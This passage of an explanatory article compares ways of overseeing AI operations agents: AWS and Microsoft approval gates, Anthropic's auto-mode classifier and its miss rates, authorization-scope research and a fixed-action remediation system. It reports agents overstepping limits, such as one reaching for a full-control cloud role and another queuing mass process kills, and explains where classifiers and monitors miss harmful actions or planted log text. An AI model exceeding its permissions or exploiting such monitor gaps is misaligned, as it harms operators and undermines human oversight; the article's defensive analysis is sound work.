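The blocked repair would have fixed the fault, because it only restored a rule that Takayama had removed. AWS may have left firewall changes off the list of permitted actions because a mistake could expose a database to the internet. But a wrong route can also cut off a network, so the list doesn't fully separate safe repairs from dangerous ones. Customers can look up the list in the AWS console, and the shop should do so before relying on the agent for night-time repairs.

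The test shows that AWS enforces its list and that an approved change can go through. Takayama didn't try to make the agent exceed an approval, so the test doesn't show that a different change would have failed. The session policy gives good reason to expect that AWS would refuse such a change, but an independent test of that would be more useful than another successful repair.

### How an approval can cover too much

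AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* shows that each decision carries the identifiers of one approval request and one paused tool call. This helps prevent an approval for one change from releasing another. The reference also gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels. A broader approval would be convenient if a repair needed the same change on ten servers, but the engineer would need to see exactly what else it allowed. Otherwise the agent could use the approval to make a change the engineer never considered.

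The system may also change between the request and the approval. If the engineer takes 20 minutes to answer, a colleague may already have manually rolled back to yesterday's version, and a second rollback might restore the version before that. AWS says its agent checks that an action is safe to apply before running it and confirms afterwards that the fault is gone. Since 2 December, AWS has also documented how to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and undo its changes.

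The protection is weaker outside AWS, because a session policy can restrict only requests to AWS. On GitHub, what the agent can change depends on the permissions of the GitHub connection. If an engineer approves a one-line fix, the agent may make it with a credential that could change the whole repository. AWS lets customers decide which actions the agent can take with each tool, so the shop could let it propose code changes but not edit the live version directly.

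If something goes wrong, AWS says customers can use CloudTrail to trace every approval and action to the person who approved it. The record would show who approved the action, but that person may have made a sensible decision based on the evidence the agent supplied.

### One click at a time

Microsoft's own rule is that every change needs approval, but it also objects that if a person has to approve each meaningful action, they are still operating the system one click at a time, only through a different interface.

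The objection is strong for an agent that makes dozens of changes in a session, but weaker for an ordinary incident. The web shop's agent made five read-only calls, which needed no approval, and proposed one change. The engineer only has to click once instead of investigating for an hour, but still gets the phone call at night. In Microsoft's example, the agent in Review mode "handles everything while you sleep", although a few lines later the engineer has to press Approve.

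Approving a whole plan at once would reduce the number of approvals, but everything after the approval would run unchecked. Microsoft points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them. AWS's staged plans are a compromise because the engineer can stop between stages, though someone still has to be available throughout.

Habituation makes the objection more serious. Each needless request uses up some of the engineer's attention, so requiring approval to restart a test server may weaken the review of changes to the production database. People might review other actions more carefully if routine ones didn't need approval.

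Microsoft suggests that customers find these routine actions by starting in Review mode, watching for two to four weeks, and switching the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. But if a team approved everything without reading it, every pattern would qualify. The trial is also short. An alert that comes once a week gives four examples in four weeks, and four successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 50%. The shop should check what happened after each approval, not just count the approvals, and watch rare alerts for much longer.

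### Classifying each action

A more ambitious answer is to have software assess each action and send only the risky ones to a person. Microsoft argues that this software can't judge from the command alone, because the same command can be routine or catastrophic. Its planned guard therefore uses three inputs:

| Input | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restarting a machine | Deallocating it |
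| Target | A disposable test machine | A machine that production depends on |
| Evidence | Proof that the machine has stopped responding | A missing or invented check |

The operation itself and the missing checks would each have given the guard a reason to stop the deallocation. But the guard is unfinished, and Microsoft has published no error rates for it. It also depends on information that many companies don't have, such as an up-to-date list of what each machine supports. Even recent evidence can be misleading, since a stranger could have planted a log entry a minute ago. Microsoft therefore wants a second source to corroborate the evidence, which helps only if that source doesn't contain the same stranger's text.

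Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is already in use. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Reads, searches and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check, because they change nothing or are easy to undo.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to a fast filter that leans towards blocking.
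3. If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it before it decides.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The classifier has to judge a command by what it does rather than how it looks, so when the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so a request to tidy up old branches doesn't permit a mass deletion.

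Anthropic published error rates for an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

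The reasoning stage removed most of the needless refusals but let more dangerous actions through. If the web shop's agent attempted 1,000 changes a year and 10 of them were dangerous, these rates would mean about four needless refusals and about two dangerous changes let through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Those actions also came from coding.

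In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history. People who approve requests can make the same mistake when they remember approving something similar.

By August 2026, the results were better. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having them check its decisions would have added very little. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

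Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The classifier has stopped mistakes on infrastructure as well as in code. At Anthropic, an agent assigned to set up read-only billing access tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Another tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

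### How much the classifier should see

Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about what evidence to use when checking an agent's actions. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and text planted in a log can't reach it. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the request.

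This suits many coding tasks, where the request and the command usually give enough information. In operations, whether an action is right often depends on what the tools returned. A classifier given only the calls in Microsoft's deallocation incident might have seen the agent query the logging service, but not that the service had failed. Microsoft's guard would see the failure, but only by reading material that outsiders can influence. The harness could instead supply the facts as typed values, such as "check 4: failed", with no free text. Anthropic has similarly told its classifier the state of the code repository and whether it is public.

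More evidence may still not help if the software doesn't know what the task allowed. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three coding products. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised, the same checkers caught far more of the actions that went beyond it:

| Product | Actions outside the scope | Missed without the statement | Missed with it | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
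|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | Fell from 42% to 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20% to 26% | Fell from 10% to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | Fell from 29% to 2% |

Claude Code's 67% is much worse than the 17% Anthropic reported, but the tests counted different things. An action can be outside the scope of a task without being dangerous, and a classifier designed to stop dangerous actions may let it through.

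Giving the checkers more information made little difference to their miss rate. Across the checkers, it was 58% with the usual information, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with details of the target as well, although the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. Stronger models from the same vendors didn't solve the problem either. Claude Code missed less with one of them, but only because that model refused to give any verdict at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

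This is a problem for Microsoft's three inputs, because the target and the evidence didn't help much on their own. The guard may need a fourth input, a statement of what the agent is allowed to do in this task. If an alert starts the agent's work, somebody has to write that statement beforehand. The shop's statement might read: "For slow pages, the agent may restart the checkout program once. It may not change the database."

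Classifiers also help against prompt injection, though how much depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run a test with 720 attempts per model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off, so the classifier could make little difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated that review.

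Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The people in its test caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through prompts during other work. Reviewing a change to a live database can involve opening the monitoring service, checking the diagnosis and asking a colleague. The shop's engineers may have time for such reviews if a classifier handles the routine actions.

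### Restricting the model to a fixed list

A company can also limit which actions the model can propose. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a system for security operations, the work of watching for intrusions and responding to them. The model never writes a command. It picks one of six actions and fills in a detail such as a network address:

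- block an address;
- kill a process;
- quarantine a file;
- delete a file;
- disable a user;
- run a script that the company has prepared.

Ordinary software uses a template to turn the model's choice into a command. It checks that the action is on the list, that the detail has the right form, and that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no suspicious characters. Planted text that persuades the model to write a destructive command has no effect, because the system has no way to accept a command the model writes.

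The researchers tested the system with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. They held every action for approval, and none ran:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 26 | 36 | All blocked the attacker's address, as intended |
| Remote control of a machine | 14 | 1 | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | Blocked an address instead of disabling the user |

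Thirty-six of the 41 proposals were correct, but all 36 were for the same simulated attack and called for the same action. All five proposals for the other two attacks were wrong. The model had only 14 billion parameters and ran on a single computer, so a stronger one might choose better.

The software would have rejected the wrong target because it didn't have the form of a process number. The four wrong actions were all on the fixed list, and the addresses were real ones from the log, so only the approval gate could have stopped them. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the list because it kept the model to a permitted action. But a permitted action can still do harm. If the shop's agent blocked its payment provider's address by mistake, the command would pass every check and customers couldn't pay.

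The researchers also put a filter around the model. It caught 94.5% of 200 planted texts, compared with 25.0% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. Most of the texts came from public collections of requests that models should refuse, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would catch a false diagnosis. The filter also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is acceptable if a person has to approve the action anyway.

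A short list of actions suits containment better than repair, because blocking an address is much the same in every incident, while repairs depend on the fault. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that installing a patch or undoing a configuration change would need a longer list or a person's approval. AWS takes the same approach with a longer list of supported actions, but that list still lacked the firewall change that Takayama needed.

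Templates for recurring faults can be narrow enough to rule out some bad choices. The web shop could offer its agent "go back to one of the last three approved releases", and the release system, not the model, would supply the list. A planted log entry might still trigger an unnecessary rollback, but it couldn't get the agent to install an old version with known security holes. If no template covered the repair, the agent would have to describe it and leave the work to an engineer.
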